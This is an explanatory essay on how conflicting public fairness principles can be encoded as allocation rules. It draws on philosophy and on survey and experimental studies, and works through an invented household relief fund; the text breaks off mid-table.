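# Turning conflicting or mixed public fairness principles into a working allocation rule

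## What must be decided before a fairness principle can run as a program?

Distributive fairness concerns how people should share something scarce, such as school places, donated kidneys or the money in a relief fund. A lay fairness principle is a statement about this from a member of the public, for example that those in need come first or that everyone should get the same. A computer cannot act on such a statement. It needs an allocation rule, which is a procedure that takes the amount available and data about the claimants (the people, households or other parties that may receive a share) and returns what each claimant gets.

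Someone must translate the stated principles into a rule. This specifier may be a programmer, a committee or a language model, and each translation is an encoding. A single stated principle usually allows several encodings, which favour different claimants.

### The main principles

Five principles cover most ideas of fair allocation. Equality gives every claimant the same share, or the same chance if the good is indivisible. Need gives more to those who lack more of something important, such as food or medical care. Merit, or contribution, gives more to those who have achieved more or paid more in. Efficiency puts the resource where it does the most good in total. Priority to the worst off starts with the claimant in the lowest position. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known version of this last principle: social and economic inequalities must work "to the greatest benefit of the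 least advantaged members of society" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*). Rawls meant this for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a single fund is already an interpretation.

In *Fair Distribution*, Moulin uses a story that goes back to Plato to show how such principles conflict. Four children want one flute. The first has far fewer toys than the others, the second worked hard at cleaning and repairing the flute, the third child's father owns it, and the fourth is the only flutist. Moulin calls these grounds compensation, reward, exogenous rights and fitness. Compensation is close to need, reward to merit, and fitness to efficiency. An exogenous right is a claim that holds regardless of who would use the thing best or who has worked for it. Ownership and the equal right to vote are both examples, so equality falls under exogenous rights in his scheme.

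An example with invented numbers illustrates the clash between efficiency and equality. Suppose each of four children gets 5 units of enjoyment from hearing the flutist and 4 from hearing anyone else, and whoever plays gets 4 more from playing. If the flutist keeps the flute, the flutist gets 9 units and the others get 5 each, for a total of 24. If the children take equal turns, each gets 5.25, for a total of 21. Taking turns lowers the total but leaves three of the four children better off.

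One principle can be read as several different rules. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) reduces each person's welfare to a single number and compares three ways of ranking claimants by it. Services for homeless people in most of the United States favour those with the lowest welfare before they receive anything. Some elite public schools pick the pupils whose welfare will be highest afterwards, even if the school adds little to it. Medical triage in war favours those whose welfare would rise most, and so passes over both the lightly wounded and those beyond saving. A principle such as "give it to those who will do best with it" could therefore mean either the schools' rule or the triage rule.

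### How institutions have mixed principles

Institutions were combining principles long before anyone wrote allocation software. Jon Elster, in *Local Justice* (1992), studied how draft boards, transplant teams, universities and employers distribute scarce goods and burdens. The "local" in the title marks the contrast with theories about the justice of a whole society. Pies and Viebranz (2007), in *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit*, sort the criteria he found into four families:

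- egalitarian criteria, such as equal shares, lotteries and rotation;
- criteria of time, such as queues, waiting lists and seniority;
- criteria of status, such as age, residence or occupation;
- criteria of situation, namely need, efficiency and merit.

Few allocation rules follow a single principle, and Elster called mixed principles "the virtually exceptionless rule in local justice". A common mixture is the point system, which scores each claimant on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight (a number that sets how much that criterion counts relative to the others) and adds up the results. American organ allocation already used points when Roth (1993) described it in a review of *Local Justice*. Patients received points for medical criteria such as tissue type and for non-medical ones such as time on the waiting list.

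Elster also found that the meaning of a single criterion could change within one institution. In kidney allocation, doctors took efficiency to mean giving the organ to the patient least likely to reject it. Efficiency could also mean maximising the years patients live without dialysis, which would favour the young, or minimising the cost of treatment, which would favour people able to return to paid work.

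Elster describes institutions moving over time from case-by-case judgement towards fixed public formulas, because judgement by officials invites bribery, caprice and scandal. A formula limits what officials may do, but someone must still use judgement to choose the criteria, and may choose them to serve a particular purpose. Elster writes that Yale's seemingly neutral policy of seeking geographical diversity among its students in the 1920s was intended to reduce the number of applicants from New York, a populous state with many Jewish residents.

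Elster pieced together what he called a common-sense conception of justice from the views of experienced decision makers. Its four steps are, in order, to maximise total welfare, to depart from that as far as necessary to bring everyone up to a minimum, to withdraw the guarantee from people who fall below the minimum through their own choices, and to restore it if severe poverty explains why they failed to plan ahead. Pies and Viebranz object that Elster is speculating about what these professionals think. The steps also come without numbers or tests, so a specifier must decide how high the minimum is and which choices count as a person's own. Roth observed that Elster's broad subject had yielded no concise set of organising principles. It offers precedents, but a specifier must still choose among them.

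### Three kinds of conflict

Stated principles can conflict in three situations, which are easy to confuse because all of them look like "mixed views" in a survey.

A single person may endorse two or more principles without fixing how they trade off. Such a view is called a hybrid principle, and it need not be contradictory. Someone can want both a decent minimum for everyone and a return for those who contributed, and a large enough fund would satisfy both wishes. But the person writing the allocation rule still lacks the rate at which to trade one for the other when money is short.

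In another, one person's answers are inconsistent. Exley and Kessler (2020) asked subjects to act as outside planners and make decisions that affected two other participants' payoffs. Each payoff had two components, small tokens and large tokens, both converted to cash. Subjects regularly evened out whichever component they were considering, and so reversed their own decisions when they faced the same choice again. No fixed rule based only on final payoffs can reproduce both decisions. The specifier has to ask again or find a reason to trust one answer over the other.

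People can also disagree with each other, even when each person is consistent. *Local Justice in America*, a volume of case studies on college admissions, kidney transplants, layoffs and immigration, describes these systems as products of a struggle between opposing principles of equal intensity. The specifier therefore needs a way to combine different people's views as well as different principles, such as a vote, an average or a negotiated compromise. An average can mislead, because different groups can produce the same one. If half of a group wants equal shares and half wants shares by contribution, the average is the same as in a group where everyone wants an even blend, although nobody in the divided group asked for a blend. Experiments and surveys are needed to find out how often people hold each kind of view.

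### Why the question arises for AI

Software already helps allocate resources. Das gives housing for homeless people, organs for transplantation and food donations as examples. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers that each used an algorithm to allocate a resource to individuals. The designers had chosen very different goals. Some programs gave priority to the most vulnerable, and others to those with the best expected outcome or the largest expected benefit. Others minimised waiting time, cost or the length of operations, and one maximised doctors' satisfaction. Vulnerability was the most common measure in healthcare and disaster response, while outcome was the most common in transplantation. Only around a third of the papers considered ethical issues in choosing the goal. This suggests that many designers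 treat a question of fairness as a technical one, though the evidence is weaker for welfare funds because healthcare made up 71% of the sample.

A more ambitious approach derives an AI system's behaviour from principles that people state or would accept. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers this approach for alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human values. It uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. The paper suggests that people behind the veil might choose certain distributive principles for advanced AI, and would probably choose different principles for a consumer service than for a system with a public function in schools or hospitals.

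In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the veil of ignorance on 2,508 people across five studies. Participants who did not know their own position more often chose a principle for AI that put the worst-off first, and more often stood by it on reflection. The researchers attribute the effect to greater attention to fairness, not to politics or attitudes to risk. This is good evidence that the conditions of choice affect which principle people pick. However, a system built on "help the worst-off first" would still need a measure of who is worst off.

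### What a rule takes in and gives out

Moulin sets out the simplest formal version of the problem. An amount *t* must be divided, and each claimant *i* has a claim *xᵢ*. If the claims add up to exactly *t*, everyone receives their claim. Usually they add up to more, and the rule must return a share *yᵢ* for each claimant so that the shares sum to *t*. A pharmacist short of a drug faces this problem with the prescribed quantities as claims, and a bankrupt firm faces it with its debts as claims.

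In both cases the claims are given in the problem, but lay principles seldom come with such claims. "Those in need come first" doesn't specify how many units of need a household has, so the specifier must construct the *xᵢ* before dividing anything.

The form of the output must also be decided. Roth reports Elster's distinction between selection, admission, and placement. Selection ranks people and hands out the good from the top until it runs out. Admission accepts everyone who passes a threshold, and placement matches people to units that differ from one another. When the good is money, the output can be an amount for each claimant.

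### Four households and one fund

In this invented example, a fund of 2,000 serves four households that differ in size, income and how much they have paid in. Participants in a consultation said, "everyone should have enough, and those who paid in should get something for it." Each of the last two columns shows what the households would receive if only one principle applied.

| Household | Members | Income | Paid in | Equal per household | By contribution |
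|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 900 | 400 | 500 | 800 |
| B | 4 | 1,600 | 100 | 500 | 200 |
| C | 2 | 700 | 300 | 500 | 600 |
| D | 1 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 400 |
| Total | 8 | 3,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The contribution split returns 2 for every 1 paid in. Compared with equal shares, A gains 300 and C gains 100, while B loses 300 and D loses 100. Equal shares do not reflect the second half of the participants' sentence, since B receives as much as A after paying in a quarter as much. The contribution split is not designed to meet the first half, though it might do so by chance. If "enough" meant 700 per household, counting income and payment together, D would have exactly enough and the others well over that amount, but D would fall short at any higher figure.

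A floor-first split is meant to respect both halves of a mixed fairness principle. The specifier sets a floor, the minimum every household should reach, and calculates each household's shortfall. The fund pays those shortfalls first, then distributes whatever remains by another principle, here in proportion to what each household paid in. A household above the floor receives nothing in the first round but may still receive a good deal in the second.

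The height of the floor therefore defines "enough" and determines how much money is left to reward contribution. A very high floor would use up the whole fund, and the procedure would then need another rule to decide who stays below the floor.

Floor-first is one of several defensible encodings, meaning encodings that a reasonable reader could accept as faithful to what participants said. A specifier could instead return part of each contribution first and spend the remainder on shortfalls, or award points for both contributions and shortfalls and divide the fund according to points. The specifier's discretion is the range of choices that the stated principles leave open.

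### The choices in any encoding

Every encoding settles the following points, whether or not the specifier notices doing so.

| Choice | What it fixes | In the household example |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | The thing whose distribution the rule judges, such as money, welfare, life-years or chances | Equal payments, or equal incomes after payment? |
| Unit | The party and period over which the rule compares shares | Households or persons? A month or several years? |
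| Way of combining | How the principles fit together | Floor first, contribution first, or both at once? |
| Weights | How much one principle or attribute counts against another | How much shortfall outweighs 100 paid in? |
| Thresholds | Where a principle starts or stops applying | What amount is "enough"? |
| Tie-breaks | Who goes first when claimants rank level | Who gets the last payment if it cannot cover two equal claims? |
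| Missing data | What the rule assumes when a fact is absent | Does a lost payment record count as zero? |

The currency people care about often cannot be observed directly, so the specifier uses a proxy. Das mentions quality-adjusted life years for medical treatment, the MELD score for the severity of liver disease and the VI-SPDAT score for the vulnerability of homeless people, and notes concerns about the validity of the VI-SPDAT score. Statistical prediction might come closer, for instance by estimating whether a household would keep its home without help. But such estimates depend on records of similar households that received similar services, and some groups have few such records, so missing data can disadvantage some claimants more than others.

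The choice of how to combine principles is just as easy to overlook. Elster pointed out that adding points makes the exchange rate between criteria constant. Suppose an employer deciding on layoffs weighs ability against the number of dependent children. If the points are added, going from no children to one offsets exactly as much ability as going from nine to ten. Anyone who finds that absurd can multiply the scores instead, so that early steps count for more. But with plain multiplication, a worker with no children scores zero however able they are, so the specifier has to adjust the formula.

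Definitions of the input data need the same care, because people respond to them. Roth reports that when waiting time earned priority for transplants, doctors began listing unborn fetuses so that they would build up time before birth. Waiting time was a reasonable sign of urgency for most patients, whose condition worsened as they waited, but many fetuses do not suffer from an organ defect until they are born. The rules for listing patients had to be revised.

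## Do people hold one fairness principle or several?

Most people seem to hold several fairness principles. In *Which Is the Fairest One of All?*, Konow (2003) compared the main theories of justice with results from surveys and experiments on what people call fair, especially people with no stake in the outcome. No theory built on a single principle fitted their answers.

People can appear to hold several principles for different reasons, and these call for different allocation rules. A person may have a stable mixture, giving each principle the same weight every time. Their answers may contain noise, changing even when nothing relevant has changed. Or their answers may depend on context, with a principle counting for more in some cases than in others.

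### Survey evidence against a single principle

Few people want equal outcomes across a whole society. Konow cites two American surveys in which 7% of 938 respondents and 3% of 1,415 favoured complete or near equality of income. Support for need varies with the alternative offered. In one of these surveys, only 13% thought family needs rather than skills should determine a person's income, but 41% agreed it would be fairer to pay people by what they need to live than by the kind of work they do. Someone designing an allocation rule who had seen only one of these answers could badly misjudge how much need should count.

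Strict priority to the worst off also gets little support. Konow described two workers on the same salary, one hard-working and productive, the other lazy and unproductive. Their supervisor raises the first worker's pay by $10,000 and cuts the second's by $1,000. Of 177 respondents, 80% called this fair, although it leaves the lower earner worse off. A pay decision in one firm is a limited test of Rawls's principle, but only one of 81 groups chose that principle in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, which Konow reviews.

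Many people, though not always a majority, favor the more efficient division when asked what is fair. In another of Konow's questions, Jane has six pies for two friends, one of whom enjoys pie twice as much as the other. Of the respondents, 56% thought three pies each was fairest, while 40% wanted to give four to the friend who enjoys them more. Konow also asked about two farmers and two tracts of land. Under one policy, they share the better tract and harvest 100 bushels each. Under the other, each works a separate tract, and they harvest 150 and 90. The unequal policy seemed fair to 62% of respondents. Support was 52% when the larger harvest was only 120 bushels, and 55% when it was 200. Konow suggests that the gain looked too small at 120 bushels and the inequality too large at 200. These differences in support were not statistically significant, though he reports significant shifts for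 a similar scenario.

Konow's own theory combines need, efficiency and equity (rewards in proportion to what people are responsible for), with weights that depend on context. Konow (2001) had already argued in *Fair and Square* that the same general principles apply everywhere and that context affects how people interpret them. In his scenario about a grant to an impoverished nation, respondents thought it fair to meet basic needs, but less so as the loss of efficiency grew. If Konow is right, a specifier can use the same principles across programs but has to find the weights again for each one.

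### Mixed people or a divided population?

The split over Jane's pies could come from two camps with firm views, or from people who all see merit in both answers and lean slightly one way. Konow favours the second reading of such results and argues that when answers divide evenly, most respondents are close to indifferent. A single answer from each person cannot show which reading is right, because committed and nearly indifferent respondents can give the same answer. The difference matters to the specifier because two camps need a compromise, while nearly indifferent people could accept either division.

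In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues ran an experiment with real money. Each player first chose how much to invest and received a rate of return they could not influence. Players then divided the proceeds, and the researchers looked for three fairness ideals in how they did so.

Suppose Ann invests 100 and gets back 400, while Ben invests 200 and gets back 200. They have 600 to divide.

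- A strict egalitarian gives each of them 300.
- A libertarian leaves each with what they produced, so Ann gets 400 and Ben 200.
- A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck, and divides by investment. Ann gets 200 and Ben 400.

The last two ideals both reward contribution but favour different people, and the same can happen in the household fund. If participants think income is largely a matter of luck, they may want to reward contributions relative to income. Household D, which paid in 200 on an income of 300, would then rank first instead of third.

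A player in Ann's position who keeps 400 may be a libertarian or may just want the money. Cappelen and colleagues therefore jointly estimated how common each ideal was and how much players valued fairness relative to their own gain. Their model assumes that each player follows one ideal, so it can show that ideals vary across a population but cannot represent a person who blends two.

Konow also reviews an experiment by Andreoni and Miller, who varied how much another person gained for each dollar a subject gave up, from 25 cents to 4 dollars. Of 176 subjects, about 47% kept nearly everything, 30% tended towards equal splits and 22% tended to maximise the total. Because each subject made choices at several of these rates, the results are better evidence of a settled principle than one answer would be.

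In the veil-of-ignorance experiments by Weidinger and colleagues, participants only had to choose between two principles, with or without knowing their own position. Their choices show which principle people prefer under given conditions, and whether that preference depends on the conditions. They don't show how much of one principle people would trade for the other, or what minimum they would guarantee everyone. Someone who would help the worst-off no matter how much others lose, someone who wants a guaranteed minimum and then the highest total, and someone who favors the worst-off 60 to 40 might all choose the same option. Writing a rule also requires people's answers about specific amounts.

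### People who change their answers

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated. Participants saw pairs of fictional patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs, and participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order.

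In the larger of two experiments, the researchers analysed answers from 52 people. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on three hard pairs. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and their answers are independent, they will give two different answers about a quarter of the time when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24). Asking five times and taking the majority would recover their usual answer about 98% of the time. Repetition therefore works well against noise, but it helps little when a person is truly indifferent, because their majority answer is due to chance.

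Carelessness does not explain the changes well. Participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, with an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one of the hard pairs. Closeness explains more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weight *βⱼ* that each participant gave to each feature *j*, using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options:

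ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ *βⱼ* (*Aⱼ* − *Bⱼ*)

The right-hand side is the difference between the two patients' weighted scores. If it is 0, the participant picks each patient half the time. A difference of 1.8 gives the higher-scoring patient an 86% chance of being picked, and 4.6 gives 99%. One fixed set of weights, applied with some randomness, can therefore produce both the steady answers to easy pairs and the unsteady ones to hard pairs. As the model predicts, participants answered the hard pairs more consistently when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54).

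A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found signs that some people's underlying views change, not only their answers. It analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. The study also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. Random error at a steady level would not produce this decline, so it points to some real drift, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

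Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on the stability of their answers and on the stability of their fitted models.

| Answers | Models | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the features they found most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started from a wider set of features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
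| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features and shifted their importance considerably |

Splitting the sample at the median classes about half of it as unstable however steady people are, so we can't infer from the group sizes how common instability is. The patterns of change are more useful. People who came to rely on fewer features may have grown tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. The specifier should trust their early answers if they were tired and their later ones if they were learning. Keswani and colleagues conclude that we can seldom tell from choices alone which happened to a given person.

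### How people explain their choices

Researchers can learn people's reasons only by asking for them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about the same kind of decision. Most combined several values, such as the transplant's expected benefit, its urgency, and the patient's past or future responsibility. Half used thresholds or weighed a feature in some other non-linear way. One participant considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is an enormous harm whether one child suffers it or two.

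Some weights also depended on other features of the case. Two participants thought that children should count only if they or the patient were young. Another gave waiting time more weight than in the previous comparison, explaining that the patients were now closer on the other features. A model with one fixed weight for waiting time would treat this person as inconsistent, even though the explanation is coherent.

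Four of the 20 changed their opinions as they talked. One said a patient's future working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. These people seem to have been still forming a view, rather than answering at random or holding a stable mixture of principles, so the specifier would do well to ask them again once they have finished thinking.

### What each pattern requires, and whether the studies can identify it

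| Pattern | How it appears in the answers | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Stable mixture | The same person trades principles at a steady rate across different cases | A rule that combines the principles |
| Noise | Answers to an identical case vary, mostly when it is close, with no trend | More answers, or an average |
| Context-dependence | Answers change predictably with a fact of the case | A condition in the rule, such as "count dependents only if they are under 18" |

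The only way to tell whether people's answers are noisy is to ask them the same question more than once. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports that when respondents had to pick one patient in each of 14 kidney comparisons, 17% of their answers went against the majority choice. Each person answered each comparison only once, so those answers could have come from people who disagreed with the majority, people who wavered, or both. The language models in the same study went against the majority in at most 6% of their answers, so anyone who used them in place of participants when writing an allocation rule would have seen too little disagreement.

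Testing the same people repeatedly does not fully separate noise from a change of principle. Boerstler and colleagues trained models on each participant's separate sessions and found that two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73%. For a simulated participant who applied one rule perfectly, the figure was 89%. The researchers take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. But a real person who applied one rule with occasional mistakes would also fall short of 89%, so the gap is compatible with either explanation.

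Testing whether people's principles depend on context requires a different method, showing the same people cases that differ in one fact. Konow changed one fact at a time but showed the versions to different respondents, so his results describe shifts in the average response. The interviewers followed individuals closely, but through only three comparisons each. This evidence strongly supports combining principles, but whoever writes the rule must base any particular condition or weight on their own consultation.

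A predictable pattern in people's answers may still not belong in the rule. *The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2024) points to framing effects, in which a changed reference point makes people reverse a preference even though the outcomes are the same. The planners in Exley and Kessler's experiment also behaved predictably, evening out whichever tokens they were looking at, but few people would defend that as a principle. A sensible check is to show participants both cases side by side and ask whether their answers should differ.

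### When the study has left something out

Defenders of lay judgement can reply that people who seem inconsistent may be responding to facts that the study omitted. The interviews give this some support. Four participants wanted more information before making a firm decision, and Keswani and colleagues note that people who fill such gaps with different assumptions on different days will give different answers. These people could still be applying the same principle each time.

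The repeated surveys neither confirm nor refute this. The listed features of a repeated pair stayed the same, so if a missing fact changed an answer, the participant must have imagined it. To test the reply, researchers would have to ask participants which fact they had in mind, supply it, and repeat the question. None of the three kidney studies did this.

A specifier can run this test on a small scale. Suppose a participant puts household D first on Monday, because it has the lowest income, and household B first on Friday. When asked why, she says that on Friday she pictured B's four members as a parent with three small children. The specifier can then tell her the members' ages and ask again. If her answers become consistent, the rule should include age as an input. If they still vary, she probably finds the two households about equally deserving, and more information about them will not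 make her answer firmer.

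## What is being shared, and among whom?

Before a program can follow the principle "give everyone an equal share", the specifier needs to know the currency (what should be equal) and the unit (which parties to compare, and over what period). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2021) treats "equality of what?" and "equality among whom?" as separate controversies. Members of the public who state a fairness principle seldom settle either one.

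How the fund of 2,000 is divided among four households depends heavily on these choices. Each row below is one reading of "equal shares". In the two rows about income, the fund raises the lowest incomes until the money runs out, and takes nothing from households already above the level those incomes reach.

| Reading of "equal shares" | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payment per household | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
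| Equal payment per person | 250 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Equal income per household | 400 | 0 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Equal income per person | 0 | 1,029 | 614 | 357 |

Household B has four members and the highest income, so it receives either the largest payment or nothing, depending on how the principle is read. "Enough for everyone" is just as incomplete, because it could mean enough money, food or warmth, for each household or for each person.

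### What should be equal?

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) compared three common answers to the title question and found fault with all of them. His test case is a disabled person who gets half as much enjoyment as someone else from any given income. As an invented example, suppose the two have 1,000 to share and enjoyment rises with the square root of income, so each extra unit of money adds less enjoyment than the one before.

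- Utilitarians want the highest total enjoyment. That gives the disabled person 200 and the other 800, because at this point one more unit of money would add the same amount to either person's enjoyment.
- Equal enjoyment requires the reverse, 800 for the disabled person and 200 for the other.
- Rawls compared people by their primary goods, such as income, rights and opportunities, which he presumed every rational person wants. Disability makes no difference on this measure, so each gets 500.

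Sen then supposes that the disabled person is cheerful by temperament and as content as anyone else. Equal enjoyment no longer justifies giving this person extra money, yet we may still think they should have help getting around. Sen concludes that such claims rest on "basic capabilities", meaning the ability to do certain basic things, such as move about, eat adequately and take part in community life. The specifier must then also set weights, since Sen grants that comparing bundles of capabilities requires them and that they depend on the society.

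Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, contrasts equal welfare with equal resources. He imagines a wealthy man drawing up a will. His children are a blind child, a playboy with expensive tastes, an aspiring politician, a poet with humble needs, and a sculptor who works in expensive materials. If the father wants them to have equal resources, and they already have similar wealth, he may well leave them equal sums. If he wants them to have equal welfare, he has to leave more to the blind child, which seems fair, but also more to the playboy, which does not seem fair to most people. Dworkin thinks the politician and the sculptor fall between these two cases.

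Dworkin prefers equality of resources, but he notes that officials who want equal welfare and know nothing about people's tastes may sensibly aim for equal incomes. So we can't tell from a program's equal payments whether the person who specified it wanted equal resources or equal welfare. The two goals lead to different payments once the program receives data about disabilities or living costs.

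Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, argued that neither welfare nor resources is enough on its own, using the example of a man whose legs are paralysed. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without first asking how unhappy he is, so welfare can't be all that matters. He can also move his arms better than most people, but doing so causes him severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Egalitarians would pay for the medicine even though he can move his arms well, so resources can't be all that matters either.

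Cohen's own answer is "equal access to advantage", which counts both kinds of misfortune but compensates people only for disadvantages that do not reflect their own choices. Someone who needs an unusual amount of heating to feel warm therefore has a claim to extra money, but someone who shops at an expensive store because he can't be bothered to walk to the market does not. Cohen disagrees with Dworkin about the heating, since Dworkin's theory would treat that need as an expensive taste.

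Anyone basing an allocation rule on Cohen's view would need to know why each household is short of money, and Cohen admits that it is often unclear whether people are responsible for their own situation. He also accepts that strictly equalising welfare would require intolerable surveillance, but he doesn't think this shows that welfare is the wrong thing to equalise.

Philosophers still disagree on this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) lists resources, opportunities, welfare, primary goods and capabilities as rival answers. But the specifier can use the list to ask participants which of these they meant.

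### The same numbers as needs, tastes and beliefs

Yaari and Bar-Hillel's *On Dividing Justly* (1984) gave people division problems in which the numbers stayed the same but their meaning changed. Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and cannot trade afterwards. In the basic version, they want the fruit only for its "vitamin F". Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either fruit.

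If Smith takes all the avocados and Jones takes *x* grapefruit, Jones gets 100*x* milligrams and Smith gets 50(24 − *x*). The two amounts are equal at *x* = 8, when each man gets 800. The total is highest at *x* = 12, when Jones gets 1,200 and Smith 600.

In a version about tastes, the same numbers were the most each man would pay for the fruit, in cents per pound. In a version about beliefs, they were the amounts of vitamin each man thought the fruit contained, and nobody knew the true amount. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also tried lower numbers for Smith. The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each division, with a dash where a division was not on the list.

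| Division | Needs, Smith 50 | Needs, Smith 20 | Needs, Smith 9.1 | Tastes, Smith 50 | Tastes, Smith 20 | Beliefs, Smith 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit to each man | 8 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 12 | 34 |
| Jones gets 2 grapefruit, Smith the rest | – | – | 38 | – | – | – |
| Jones gets 4, Smith the rest | – | 82 | – | – | 6 | – |
| Jones gets 6, Smith the rest | 0 | 4 | 27 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
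| Jones gets 8, Smith the rest | 82 | 7 | 6 | 28 | 28 | 51 |
| Jones gets 9, Smith the rest | 8 | – | – | 24 | – | 4 |
| Jones gets 12, Smith the rest | 2 | 3 | 12 | 35 | 47 | 7 |
| Number of respondents | 163 | 146 | 52 | 122 | 102 | 145 |

When the numbers described needs, 82% chose the division that gave both men the same amount of vitamin. Just as many did so when Smith's number fell to 20, although equality then left each man with only 400 milligrams. When it fell to 9.1, equality would have left each with about 200 milligrams, and support dropped to 38%. Most people wanted to meet both men's needs equally, but not when doing so left them both with so little.

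Respondents answered differently when the two men differed in their tastes. Only 28% equalised the men's valuations of their shares, while 35% chose the highest total. When Smith's number fell to 20, 6% equalised the valuations and 47% chose the highest total. Respondents who had compensated Smith for a poor metabolism would probably not have compensated him for a weak liking for fruit, but each person answered only one version, so we can't compare the same person's answers to both.

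Respondents were more divided when the problem involved the men's beliefs. A third split both kinds of fruit equally, which makes sense if the true vitamin content is the same for both men whatever they think it is. About half equalised the amounts of vitamins the men believed they were getting. In another problem about beliefs, two brothers who are not on speaking terms inherit $1,000. One is sure the estate is worth $1,200 and the other is sure it is worth $800. Of 62 respondents, 52% gave each brother $500, and 48% gave $600 to the first and $400 to the second, so that each would believe he had received half.

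Describing the numbers as needs doesn't by itself determine which division people choose. In a further version, Jones needed vitamin F from the grapefruit and, to absorb it, half as much vitamin G from the avocados. Smith needed only vitamin G. The two men could receive the same combinations of benefits as in the basic version. Yet only 37% of 110 respondents equalised the benefits, while 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, up from 2% in the basic version, possibly because this outcome splits the avocados equally and they are the only fruit both men can use. The researchers mistakenly left one of the five original outcomes off the list, but only 8% had chosen it in the basic version.

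These results are a problem for any rule that reduces each claimant to a number. Yaari and Bar-Hillel compared nine formal methods of division, and each gave the same answer for tastes as for needs. One, which they associate with Dworkin, gives each man half of everything and lets them trade at market prices before the division is final. It awards Jones all the grapefruit, an answer that 35% of respondents supported for tastes and 2% for needs. A specifier therefore has to record what each number measures, and may have to write different rules for different kinds of claim. Some claims will be hard to label. Yaari and Bar-Hillel cite Dworkin's sculptor, whose demand for expensive materials could be a need, a taste or a matter of productivity.

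The differences between versions are large, but the setting was unusual. Most respondents were young applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who had five minutes to answer the question at the end of their entrance examination. Many may have looked for a correct solution rather than consulted their sense of fairness. The answer sheets listed the amounts of vitamin as well as fruit in each option, which may have made equal amounts stand out. However, lecture audiences usually gave very similar answers to the same questions.

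### Money or goods

People also judge equal shares to be less fair when the fund hands out money instead of goods. DeVoe and Iyengar (2010), in *Medium of Exchange Matters*, asked 286 people to rate the fairness of dividing a bonus equally among ten sales staff, from 1 (extremely unfair) to 9 (extremely fair). The average rating was 5.46 for money, 5.93 for credit card points that could buy a range of goods and services, 6.63 for vacation days, and 6.66 for boxes of chocolate. Doubling the bonus had no significant effect.

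Money differs from chocolate in many ways, so a second experiment, with 442 people, varied only what the points could buy, with every point worth $1. Equal division scored 5.56 when staff could spend the points on books, music, films and electronics, and 6.18 when they could spend them on only one of the four. DeVoe and Iyengar conclude that the more a resource works as a medium of exchange, the more people apply market norms, where rewards depend on contributions.

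The gaps are modest on a nine-point scale, and even an equal split of money scored above the midpoint. The scenarios concerned bonuses at work, where people expect pay to reflect performance. In an earlier pilot by the same researchers, staff of a multinational company in eight countries rated an equal division of profits 2.50 and a division based on each employee's input 5.16. It is uncertain whether the effect would appear for a relief fund, but a specifier who consults people about food parcels shouldn't assume they would want the same rule for cash.

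The wording of a question can also unintentionally determine what people try to divide fairly. Participants who see only a table of payments may even out the payments without thinking about income, much as Exley and Kessler's planners did with tokens.

### Household or person

Suppose participants agree that the currency is money income. The specifier still has to decide how a household's size affects what counts as enough. If the floor for one person is *F*, the floor for a household of *n* people can be

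*F* × *nᵉ*

where *e* sets how quickly needs grow with size. At *e* = 0, every household has the same floor. At *e* = 1, a household of four needs four times as much as a single person. Statisticians often use *e* = 0.5, the square root, because people who live together share the costs of rent, heating and appliances. A household of four then needs twice as much as a single person.

The next table shows a floor-first split of the fund at three such floors. This split first brings every household up to the floor, then shares the remainder in proportion to contributions. With a floor of 1,000 per household, for example, A is short by 100, C by 300 and D by 700. Paying these sums leaves 900, or 0.90 for every 1 paid in, so A gets 100 to reach the floor and 360 from the remainder.

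| Floor | Paid for shortfalls | Left to reward contributions | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per household | 1,100 | 900 | 460 | 90 | 570 | 880 |
| 600 per person | 1,600 | 400 | 160 | 840 | 620 | 380 |
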